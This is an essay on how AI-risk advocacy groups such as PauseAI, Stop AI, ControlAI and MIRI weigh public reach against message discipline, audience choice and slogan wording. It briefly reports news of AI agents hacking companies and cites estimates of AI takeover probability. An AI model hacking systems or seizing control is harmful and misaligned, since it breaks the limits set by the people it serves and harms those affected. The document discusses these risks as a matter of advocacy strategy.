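# How AI-risk advocacy groups balance public reach against message discipline and community norms

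## The groups, their aims and the choice they face

AI-risk advocacy groups campaign for governments and companies to slow, restrict or stop work on the most advanced AI systems. Most of their founders think such systems could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Apart from a couple of older research and grant-making bodies, the groups were founded in 2023 or later, and most are small. They disagree about whether to ask for a temporary pause or a permanent ban, and about whether getting arrested helps their cause.

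The groups also share a practical problem. They want many supporters, and they want those supporters to repeat a clear message and behave well. Attracting more supporters often makes this harder, though not always.

### Terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Present-day harms are those that AI already causes, or that critics say it causes, such as job loss or the copying of artists' work. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student profiled in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, is worried about existential risk. She put her degree on hold because she believes AI could end humanity within two years. An illustrator who objects that AI companies copy her drawings is worried about a present-day harm.

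A pause is a halt to developing the most advanced general-purpose AI. Its supporters usually want it by international treaty, since a country that stopped alone would expect its rivals to carry on. PauseAI (2024) proposed that nobody be allowed to train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee of safety. A system counted as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took over 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers expected it to outperform GPT-4. The limit did not cover narrow tools, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. AI companies exceeded the limit long ago, so a pause that began now would start from systems far more capable than GPT-4.

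Some advocacy groups play both an inside and an outside game. The inside game means seeking change through experts, officials and company staff. It produced ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 UK parliamentarians back. The outside game means seeking change through public pressure, such as a march on Downing Street.

Reach is the number and range of people a group's outreach touches or recruits. PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, drew two people. Joseph Miller, now the group's director, recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that Alistair Stewart organised the protest and Miller turned up.

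Message discipline means keeping everyone who speaks for a group to the same few claims and demands. Before a joint march in February 2026, Miller gave PauseAI UK its own sign-up page and demands to keep its message on the risks of future AI. Community norms are the written and unwritten rules on how members argue, behave and protest. PauseAI, for instance, bans its members from illegal activity, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter.

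### From online forums to street marches

Until 2023, the people who worried that AI could cause human extinction came mostly from two overlapping communities, LessWrong and effective altruism. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. People from both took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, where they argued for caution. Transformer credits this insider approach with some results, including testing requirements in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded.

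In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed the statement, including the heads of leading AI companies. ControlAI still builds its campaign page around it.

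Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that same month and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. FLI's letter inspired the name, and FLI has since become the group's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, founded PauseAI US as a separate organisation. She recalls in *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile, that after the letter she saw a way to help "that wasn't being tried". ControlAI also began in 2023, as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture.

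Stop AI followed in 2024. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI until Elmore threw them out. She told Goldman that the two wanted to hold illegal protests, which PauseAI rejects. That October, Stop AI planned a sit-in to block OpenAI's entrance. One of its organisers promised in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that the action would be peaceful and ruled out working with any activist who planned otherwise.

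In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The book's website invites readers to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty, but the march will happen only if 100,000 people pledge. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the site, explains that small marches "can send the wrong message". At one point the page's counter stood at 1,056. PauseAI UK evidently sees small protests differently, since it began with two people on a pavement.

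The marches of 2026 were larger. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports an estimated 300 people at the peak of the February march in London, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered a rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 20 October, which was part of a nationwide action.

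London then had two marches in a fortnight, each from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. PauseAI led the first, on 21 November, to call for a moratorium on advanced AI. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported around 1,000 people at what PauseAI called its largest rally yet, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds. The climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, a newer British group, organised the second, on 5 December, which drew hundreds of people to call for state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres.

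### What each group wants

The groups differ most over how much they want stopped. Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as smarter-than-human AI. It gives mass job loss as a reason alongside extinction. PauseAI US asks for a halt to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, "until it is safe to proceed". MIRI proposes a treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to describe an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research.

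ControlAI words its demand in two ways. On its campaign page, it calls for prohibiting superintelligence. In the statement that British parliamentarians support, it asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", wording that a cautious minister could sign more easily.

Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in late 2025 with Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. The group's *Let People Control AI* calls on the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI. The group does not ask for a pause or a ban. Its complaints are mostly about present-day harms, but a member who interrupted a panel in London in September 2026 spoke both of a 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy everyone and of data centres causing drought, as Anadolu Agency's *Londra'daki yapay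 zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* reported.

The clearest contrast on law-breaking is between Stop AI and the two PauseAI organisations. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likened Stop AI's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, climate groups known for civil disobedience (breaking the law openly and nonviolently in protest). PauseAI promised that the February march would be "nonviolent, legal" and held with the agreement of the police. ControlAI organises no demonstrations, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and MIRI and FLI work mostly through research, publications and open letters. Because a rule about protest would have little relevance to these three groups, the last column of the table describes what they do instead.

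| Group | Aim | Main audience | Tactics | Breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A global pause by treaty | The public in many countries, and their governments | Marches, leafleting, local volunteer groups | Forbids it |
| PauseAI US | A pause on frontier AI until it is safe | Americans of all political affiliations; Congress | Media work, volunteer groups, petitions, grassroots lobbying | Forbids it |
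| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AGI | The public and AI companies, mainly in San Francisco | Sit-ins, blockades, protests at company offices | Accepts it if non-violent |
| ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence | Legislators, especially in the UK | Lobbying, signed statements, advertising | Not among its methods |
| MIRI | A treaty halting work towards superintelligence | Policymakers; readers of the book | Research, treaty drafts, a march if 100,000 people pledge | Not among its methods |
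| Future of Life Institute | No unsafe superintelligence | Experts, public figures, faith leaders, the wider public | Open letters, grants to other groups | Not among its methods |
| Pull The Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | The British public | Marches, local meetings, petitions, interrupting an event | Pledges non-violence; its home page has no rule on legality |

Outsiders tend to lump these groups together, which the groups dislike. When Transformer published its guide in November 2025, PauseAI supporters complained in the comments about the label "anti-AI", and one insisted that the group opposed only AGI. Transformer amended the article to clarify that not all the groups oppose every form of AI. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher, so the newsletter has an indirect financial tie to the people it covers.) Five months later, Fortune still called PauseAI and Stop AI "anti-AI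 groups" in its headline on Goldman's article.

### The choice

A group that widens its appeal hopes to gain supporters, money and political influence, partly because its opponents are well funded. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development. The protest groups have far less money, but they can hope to build a constituency, meaning voters organised visibly enough that politicians expect them to reward or punish a decision. Wider support could also bring more small donations, which would give some independence to a group like PauseAI, which has one dominant funder.

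But a group that appeals widely cannot choose who joins, and some recruits will have other aims. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations for October's protest, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate campaigners of the Sunrise Movement. Only a few of the 18 were founded to campaign on AI. Other recruits will understand the issue badly, at least according to those who raised it first. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor grasp of the situation, citing arguments about data centres' water use as an example.

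A very few of the people these groups reach may be dangerous. The man accused of trying to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, though he held no role in the group.

Elmore told Goldman that her organisation vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging for reasons like this. But vetting is slow. PauseAI has invited each new volunteer to a one-on-one call. Suppose 20,000 people sign up in a fortnight and one in ten wants to volunteer. At half an hour each, the calls alone would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's full-time work. The group could skip the calls or let most of the newcomers leave.

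The two goals can also help each other, because a clear demand gives newcomers something to agree to. PauseAI US makes this argument for its slogan that nobody knows how to build powerful AI safely, so developers should wait until they do. Voters can understand that and ask a politician for it, whereas a discussion of technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) leaves most people with nothing to do. A fixed demand can also serve as the entry test. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, described the group to Transformer as a big tent, open to people with any reason for worrying about AI provided they agree with its proposed solutions, so an illustrator and an astrophysics student can both join. PauseAI's 2024 proposal included a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, partly to help with copyright and partly to slow the technology down.

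It is harder to say how many people a clear demand recruits by itself. PauseAI UK had been making much the same demand for three years before sign-ups surged in September 2026, and by Miller's account the group had grown fairly steadily until then. The news changed that month, with Coxon's resignation and reports of AI agents hacking companies. Most likely, the news frightened people and the demand gave them something to support. Tens of thousands signed up in September, but only about 1,000 marched two months later.

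## Deciding whether to address the mass public or a selected audience

An advocacy group has to choose its audience before it can settle on a demand. It can try to reach everyone or pick a smaller audience, such as legislators and their staff. PauseAI chose the general public. Some of its sharpest critics share its fears about AI but think this was a mistake.

### The case for a selected audience

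Effective altruists had a similar argument about charity years earlier. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, had become wary of the mass media. Vaughan used "fidelity" to mean how much of an idea survives as people pass it on. In the children's game of telephone, players garble a message as they whisper it down a line, but far more of it survives if each player writes it down.

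Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it has room for, how much detail it can carry, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback and can adjust. A long private conversation does well on all four criteria, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails on all of them. Earning to give, the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary, served as a warning. Its promoters had set out the conditions and exceptions in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, but the press turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

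Vaughan explained why this does harm using a model from Owen Cotton-Barratt, another effective altruist, which separates how much people know about an idea from how much they like it. Publicity that raises awareness without winning people over may bring in some recruits now but put off a larger number who would have joined after a better introduction. The Centre for Effective Altruism therefore moved its effort towards books, podcasts and face-to-face meetings. It later narrowed its audience further in *Models of Community Building*, choosing to concentrate on informing people who were already sympathetic because it found feelings harder to change than knowledge.

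*Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, by a campaigner with more than six years' experience in political social media, replies that staying quiet does not keep an idea intact, because other people describe it anyway and the public judges it by their version. This point seems stronger for AI than for charity, since AI companies were always going to talk to the public about their products. The fidelity model also matters less for a short demand. A call not to build superintelligence keeps its meaning through many retellings, but an argument for a particular limit on training does not.

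Two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that AI policy depends on details that a crowd cannot follow. He was writing for funders and policy groups who had started to think that politicians would act on AI safety only under pressure from an organised public. He thought that arguments about losing control of AI had never caught on as a political platform, so a mass movement would have to recruit people through fear for their jobs, concern for the environment or dislike of technology companies.

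Leicht first argues that a mass movement can't easily change its demands. Nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe, and the best guess changes with the technology, including how good Chinese models are and how much computing goes into running models rather than training them. A movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. A small group of experts can switch policies, but people who joined a movement for the sake of one policy may treat the change as a betrayal. Leicht notes that the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind a single goal, but nobody could move them on to another issue afterwards.

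Members of AI-risk groups cannot easily tell whether they are winning. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show their supporters why. Campaigners have no similar measure for the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may even be defeats, such as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

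With no stable demand and no visible progress, Leicht expects the movement to drift, its aims gradually changing along with its membership. He also expects outsiders to capture it and use it for their own ends. Causes close to AI safety, such as opposition to big corporations, are easier to explain and more popular. Many laws would satisfy voters who want AI regulated but wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely, so politicians could then easily pass one of those instead.

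Leicht's other two objections would hold even if the movement never drifted. One is that organised support looks manufactured. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Much of the opposition to the ban came through Steve Bannon, a populist broadcaster, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and Leicht thinks it worked because senators believed it was genuine. If AI safety groups had spent the previous months organising on the populist right, supporters of the ban could have traced the phone calls to the groups' funders. He argues that politicians have little interest in the votes of 5,000 activists and pay attention to them as a sign of what many more people think. Activists who have been recruited and placed are a much weaker sign of that.

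Leicht also argues that experts would suffer by association. Few people know much about AI safety, so they would judge the field by its most visible protest, and opponents would use the protesters' worst moments against policy researchers. Leicht accepts that a radical flank (the more confrontational part of a movement) can help the moderates when the public can tell the two apart. He doubts that the public could tell them apart in AI safety, partly because the same funders support both.

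His alternative is a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for particular people on one issue. The model is Encode, a youth advocacy organisation that made progress through its work on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Other groups might represent workers or artists. A group with one cause is harder to capture, and its mistakes do less damage to AI safety researchers because few people would connect the two.

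Funding is a problem for Leicht's proposal. If AI safety donors paid for the narrow groups, opponents could trace that money too, and a youth group secretly meant to help prevent extinction would look worse than a march held openly for that purpose. If the donors did not pay, the groups would have no particular reason to help when a bill concerned superintelligence rather than abusive images. The proposal works best where a group's members already want the same law as AI safety researchers.

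### The case for addressing the public

Elmore had argued the opposite to effective altruists in 2023. She wrote that people worried about AI were using only half the available methods because they had got used to a time when the public would have laughed at them. Polls now showed majorities in favour of slowing AI down, and almost nobody was organising those people. Public campaigning would also draw on newcomers without technical skills, and she had been one herself.

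Elmore drew a comparison with animal welfare. The Humane League, a charity that wins welfare promises from food companies, also holds protests, and more radical activists break into farms at night to film conditions. Companies agree to reforms more readily when the alternative is worse publicity. While the Humane League was attacking the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media, another charity, the Good Food Institute, was celebrating Tyson's investment in a company developing alternative meat. Elmore took this as evidence that protesters need not undermine the insiders' work.

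Elmore also had an answer to the problem of changing demands, two years before Leicht raised it. She argued that campaigners only have to show support for what a law should achieve, and that legislators and experts can work out the text. Leicht thinks a movement loses its value this way, because the vaguer its support, the more easily a politician can satisfy it with something useless. Much of their disagreement is about whether a crude law would help. Elmore thought it often would, since delay was valuable in itself, and pointed out that US federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to write the environmental assessments required for some projects. If only a well-designed law reduces the risk, Leicht's argument is stronger.

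Elmore added that insiders can be captured too, since people who depend on AI companies for jobs or access to their models may come to share the companies' views. She also said the public finds it strange that anyone would help build a technology they call deadly. Her biggest worry about public campaigning was party politics. If Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. She thought AI would become a partisan issue anyway, and that a broad coalition would be the best protection.

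In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a PauseAI funding appeal from around June 2026, Matilda da Rui and Fournes make a more detailed argument. They ask readers to imagine a member of the European Parliament who receives an excellent briefing on extinction risk. She believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry that her government wants to attract, and none of her voters has ever written to her about AI. They argue that a better briefing would not help, because she already agrees, and that she needs voters who will remember at the next election what she did.

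Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, who used to work in finance, also compares politicians who speak about extinction before their colleagues do to someone who picks an empty restaurant for a date. If the food is bad, that person takes all the blame, however good the reviews were. A full but ordinary restaurant is safer because the crowd shares the blame. By this reasoning, a movement would reduce the risk to politicians because others would be speaking out too.

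PauseAI also has one real case. At its conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and the campaign wanted to hear this. Da Rui and Fournes also mention a counterexample, the moratorium on human cloning, which governments agreed to without a strong constituency behind it. They argue that far more money and power are at stake with AI, so a treaty needs such a constituency as a counterweight, while the cloning agreement did not.

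They list five conditions for a pause: a public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical framework, and the ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action. PauseAI works on the mandate, the political will and the readiness for a crisis. It leaves elite agreement and the technical framework mostly to experts and policy organisations.

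This division of labour comes from Bill Moyer, an American activist and strategist, whose Movement Action Plan holds that a lasting movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall if one is missing. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Change agents organise them. Reformers work inside institutions on laws and briefings, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes cast PauseAI as the change agent and put MIRI and ControlAI among the reformers. They reserve the rebel role for groups that build on general hostility to AI, and say PauseAI's own protests are meant to show how large and serious its constituency is. They call the scheme a practitioner's heuristic, which is fair, since it describes how activists might divide the work but is not evidence that a group playing one of the roles will succeed.

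They use the sociologist Charles Tilly to explain what makes politicians notice a movement. Tilly named four qualities:

- worthiness: the members come across as respectable and serious
- unity: they want the same thing
- numbers: there are a lot of them
- commitment: they will give up time or comfort for the cause

Da Rui and Fournes use this to answer the complaint that a mass movement will send politicians many bad letters. They reply that experts make the argument, and the letters only have to show that voters care. Experienced volunteers can show worthiness by meeting politicians in person.

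But the four qualities can conflict. Every newcomer adds to the group's numbers, but one who joined because of data centres may reduce its unity. PauseAI has also made commitment harder to detect. Da Rui and Fournes say that letters impress politicians because the writers took the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. The group's lobbying tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. A politician's office that knows this has less reason to be impressed by a thousand emails.

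A commenter who otherwise liked the strategy pointed out that geography is another weakness. American and Chinese companies build the most advanced AI, and PauseAI (as distinct from PauseAI US) has no chapter in either country. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to go through if American rather than Australian policymakers started it, but admitted having no evidence for the figure. PauseAI's Australian volunteers answered that other countries can press both powers to negotiate, and that a proposal from a neutral country would not look like surrender to either of them.

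### Who would steer the movement

A commenter in the same discussion passed on an objection from a private group chat, which the commenter only partly believed. It held that if PauseAI gathers a great deal of political will, more skilled political actors will notice and redirect it, whatever the marchers are asking for, because the people who gathered it are amateurs at politics. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up to protect the public from the railroads and which the railroads may have ended up using to suppress competition.

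In the AI version of this scenario, leading companies form a consortium for self-regulation and win seats on the panel that decides which research is safe. The panel then bans everyone else's research and exempts the companies' own, perhaps in the name of safety. The public thinks it has won, but the companies continue the dangerous work with fewer rivals. On this view, private diplomacy is less vulnerable to such a takeover because a small negotiation gives outsiders less to take control of.

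PauseAI replied that this describes a shapeless crowd with no clear demand, such as Occupy Wall Street. It argued that an organised movement with one precise demand would notice if somebody replaced it with a fake one, and that the policy groups could draft a treaty with such tricks in mind. PauseAI also has internal safeguards, including the power to withdraw its name from a chapter. As a small piece of evidence, one of its Australian directors described a volunteer suggesting guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, a representative of another chapter, who had worked on climate change, warned that companies could use them for the equivalent of greenwashing.

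The reply is more convincing about PauseAI itself than about the result of its work. Although the group can expel a chapter that changes the message, it cannot stop a government from signing a treaty full of exemptions and claiming the marchers' support. Another commenter made a better defence, arguing that the objection applies to any attempt at regulation, public or private, and that even a company-run cartel would race less than companies competing freely. The first commenter answered that entrenching the AI companies could be worse than doing nothing, but still favoured campaigning for a halt.

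### Where MIRI and ControlAI place themselves

PauseAI counts MIRI and ControlAI among the insiders, but both now address the public as well. MIRI spent most of its first two decades on technical research for a small readership. In 2023 it changed course and adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and continued research. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said more bluntly that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

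MIRI reaches the public through the book, interviews and, since June 2026, a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch (MIRI, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, 2026). It reaches officials through treaty drafts, private conversations and documents such as a memo, updated in October 2026, that collects Chinese statements in favour of international AI governance. MIRI hopes that progress with each audience will help with the other. In its plans for 2026, MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, and that people listen better when they hear about the danger through sources they already trust. It added that it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action. MIRI does not try to organise the public, apart from its conditional plan for a march on Washington.

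ControlAI began with legislators and is moving towards the public. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (April 2026), its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that public awareness has to be widespread, because a government will ignore a demand from one small faction. They also argue that it has to be specifically about extinction, because people who vaguely dislike AI will accept half-measures. ControlAI therefore counts it as a failure if its staff spend time promoting concerns such as job loss. This approach is nearly the opposite of Leicht's advice to work through narrow issues, and it challenges his assumption that a mass audience requires a broad message.

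The organisation ran three campaigns in quick succession in its first months, including one against deepfakes, but it has campaigned only on extinction since the end of 2024. Andrea Miotti, its chief executive, gave a further reason in a forum discussion. Miotti would consider it a bad outcome, though better than extinction, if a general anti-technology coalition won the ban and went on to prohibit other technologies.

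ControlAI addresses both legislators and the public. Its staff brief legislators, ask them to sign the campaign statement, and later count how many have spoken publicly about extinction or superintelligence. About half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign, according to ControlAI (2026). In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. The group reaches the public through advertisements, paid collaborations with video makers, and an online tool for writing to legislators. By April, 30,000 people had used the tool to send more than 200,000 messages.

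With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, buy about two billion views of its advertisements in the United States and try to grow its mailing list from 180,000 people to two million. About 2 per cent of subscribers currently act on a request to contact their representatives. If that rate held with the larger list, each request would produce 40,000 responses, or about 90 for each member of the House of Representatives if the subscribers were all American and evenly spread across districts. An office would probably notice 90 messages in a week, but that number would be unlikely to make a member worry about re-election. ControlAI is therefore considering focusing on selected states.

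Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning an international ban at roughly 10 per cent on $50 million a year and 30 per cent on $500 million, but admit that these figures are mostly gut feeling. A reader in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a LessWrong discussion of the plan, asked why the higher figure was 30 per cent and not 3 or 0.3. The discussion also covered what powerful people do once they understand the risk, since the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic understood it and built AI companies. ControlAI's side answered that an entrepreneur and an AI researcher had done what their jobs led them to do, and that democratic institutions behave differently.

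### Which premises can be checked

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that could be established. Leicht claims that demands go out of date. The numbers in PauseAI's 2024 proposal did, as he predicted, but its headline demand for a pause by treaty has not needed to change. ControlAI dropped deepfakes without obvious trouble, which fits his view that small professional groups can change direction easily. Nobody has yet seen how a mass membership would react to such a change. Da Rui and Fournes say they would support a better policy than a pause if one appeared, but it is unclear whether thousands of marchers would do the same if asked. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) looks for lessons in the nuclear freeze movement, which is a closer comparison than Brexit because it also campaigned to halt a dangerous technology.

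A regular survey of members would reveal any drift in their concerns. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, though the chapter keeps extinction at the centre of what it tells politicians and journalists. Reports of the London march in February 2026 conflict. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present-day harms arrived at the demand for a pause by themselves during the assembly afterwards. One attendee disagrees, saying that each table listed its worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the pause beforehand. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. A short questionnaire before and after the assembly would have settled most of the disagreement.

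Leicht was right that populists would take an interest in AI safety. In November 2026, the manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, now an adviser to the Guardrails Alliance, urged AI safety advocates to adopt the methods of the populist left. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) describes AI safety as essentially a fight against corporate power, but still includes pausing frontier development and banning superintelligence among the possible remedies. So the reasons for joining are changing, as Leicht expected, but the demand for a pause or ban has so far remained.

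His argument about manufactured support relies on something that did not happen. PauseAI did campaign against the ban on state AI laws, but by his own account this did no harm, because its effort was so small next to Bannon's. A researcher could test for this harm by showing legislative staff identical letters, telling half of them which organisation had arranged the campaign, and comparing how seriously each half took the letters. Harm by association is harder to isolate. ControlAI reported having briefed more than 200 lawmakers by January 2026 and 279 by March, and what was then the largest AI safety march took place between those dates. Protest evidently did not stop every lawmaker from accepting a briefing, but much of the increase was in Canada and Germany, where few politicians would have heard about a march in London.

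PauseAI's central premise, that politicians need voters behind them, looks too strong for small favours. Half of the UK lawmakers ControlAI briefs will sign a statement, and probably not all of them had heard from worried constituents first. Signing is a small commitment, however. After a commenter cited an American executive ban on Fable, one of Anthropic's models, Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without voters behind them. But he argued that they will not hold to a binding international pause without that support, because another leader can undo what one leader does overnight. The easiest test would be for ControlAI or PauseAI to choose at random which legislators its supporters write to, then compare how those legislators and the rest speak, table amendments and vote.

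The case for building political will at all rests on much less certain estimates. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the chance of AI taking over is about 45 per cent if the world tries roughly as hard as it does today, and about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. Nobody can check those figures in advance, but they explain why campaigners who expect to fail still think the attempt is worthwhile.

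Events have already tested a claim by PauseAI's Da Rui and Fournes that a movement has to be ready before a crisis because the surge of public interest will be brief. They said that newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation could absorb them, and that its money would run out in October. Fournes was at least 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement within two years. The surge came in September, about three months after their appeal. In late November, Vael Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were still badly underfunded and needed money within weeks.

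## Choosing a public demand and the words for it

Once a group has chosen its audience, it has to decide what to ask for and how to word it briefly enough for a placard. PauseAI's 2024 proposal included several technical limits and a copyright rule, but the group's name shortens the demand to two words, "pause AI".

### One demand or several

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. They describe a pause as a way to buy time, and they expect the people they organise to be useful to any serious safety law.

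A group that campaigns for a single demand can also win something other than what it asked for. PauseAI says its Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, to suggest conditional restrictions on developing models above certain capability thresholds. PauseAI keeps smaller demands off its placards, but its chapters make them when they approach particular people. The German chapter persuaded 152 professors to sign a call for the government to support red lines, meaning limits that AI developers must not cross. The British chapter collected signatures from 60 policymakers on a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

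A public demand is awkward for protesters who privately suspect the policy might be wrong. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, from October 2023, the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles had carried a sign reading "Careful Now" at a protest Elmore organised outside Meta's San Francisco office. He wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and still fully endorse. He told Elmore that it felt "almost dishonest" to yell for a policy when he thought there was at least a 20 per cent chance it would make things worse.

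Elmore answered that listeners do not take in a policy at that level of detail. She said people who see "Pause AI" conclude that AI is dangerous and that they could support a solution that doesn't involve building it. In her view, a short slogan is less specific but still correct, because campaigners are pushing for a general direction rather than an exact policy. A fellow organiser had gone further, saying he was unsure that a pause was a good idea but more confident that campaigning for one was.

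Miles then pointed out that people could take "Pause AI" to mean stopping all AI, including narrow systems that would save lives. Elmore had just called the slogan hard to misread in a dangerous way. She replied that she thought she did mean both development and deployment, since she wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe. Two people who knew the subject well had been using the same two words for different policies. (PauseAI's 2024 proposal was closer to Miles's view, as it exempted narrow tools.)

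They also discussed adding a qualification to "Pause AI", such as "but not sure", if a slogan has room for about five words. Another speaker thought the extra words would be better used to narrow the demand, as in "Pause Frontier AI", than to express general doubt. Elmore liked "Pause God-like AI" but worried that some people believe no AI could ever resemble a god. Her organisation, PauseAI US, now asks for a pause on frontier AI.

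Miles was more worried about what campaigning does to the campaigner. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. He feared that someone might choose a phrasing because it persuades people, forget that this was the reason, and end up believing the distorted version. They would find it painful to change their mind after saying it loudly in public. Elmore thought people could switch between the two modes, and that LessWrong's members were often paranoid about politics contaminating their thinking. By the end, Miles had moved towards thinking that their reluctance to consider advocacy was itself a failure of rationality, though he still did not want to do it himself.

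Miles's 20 per cent doesn't seem a good reason to stay quiet. A voter who is 80 per cent sure about a candidate can put a poster in the window, and nobody will mistake it for a claim of certainty. The voter would be dishonest only if they claimed to be certain when a neighbour asked. A campaign can work the same way if its organisers admit their doubts in conversation and on their website. This doesn't address Miles's other worry, about habits of mind, which is much harder to check.

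### Naming extinction or leading with jobs

In the same month, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, the AI startup from which ControlAI grew, published the essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" on LessWrong. They had talked to investors, politicians and AI safety researchers about a moratorium. Leahy and Alfour wrote that too many of these people wanted progress towards AGI to stop but thought this infeasible, and so argued in public for something milder and kept quiet about their real view for fear of losing credibility.

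Leahy and Alfour called this lying even when every sentence was true, because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief. They also thought it was bad strategy, because each person who keeps quiet makes those who speak up look more extreme, and people who agree then cannot speak up together. Da Rui and Fournes hope to reverse this process. They think many people hide their worry about AI because they assume it is unpopular, and that each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Miles also used the word "cowardice", for people who avoided advocacy because AI companies might not hire them.

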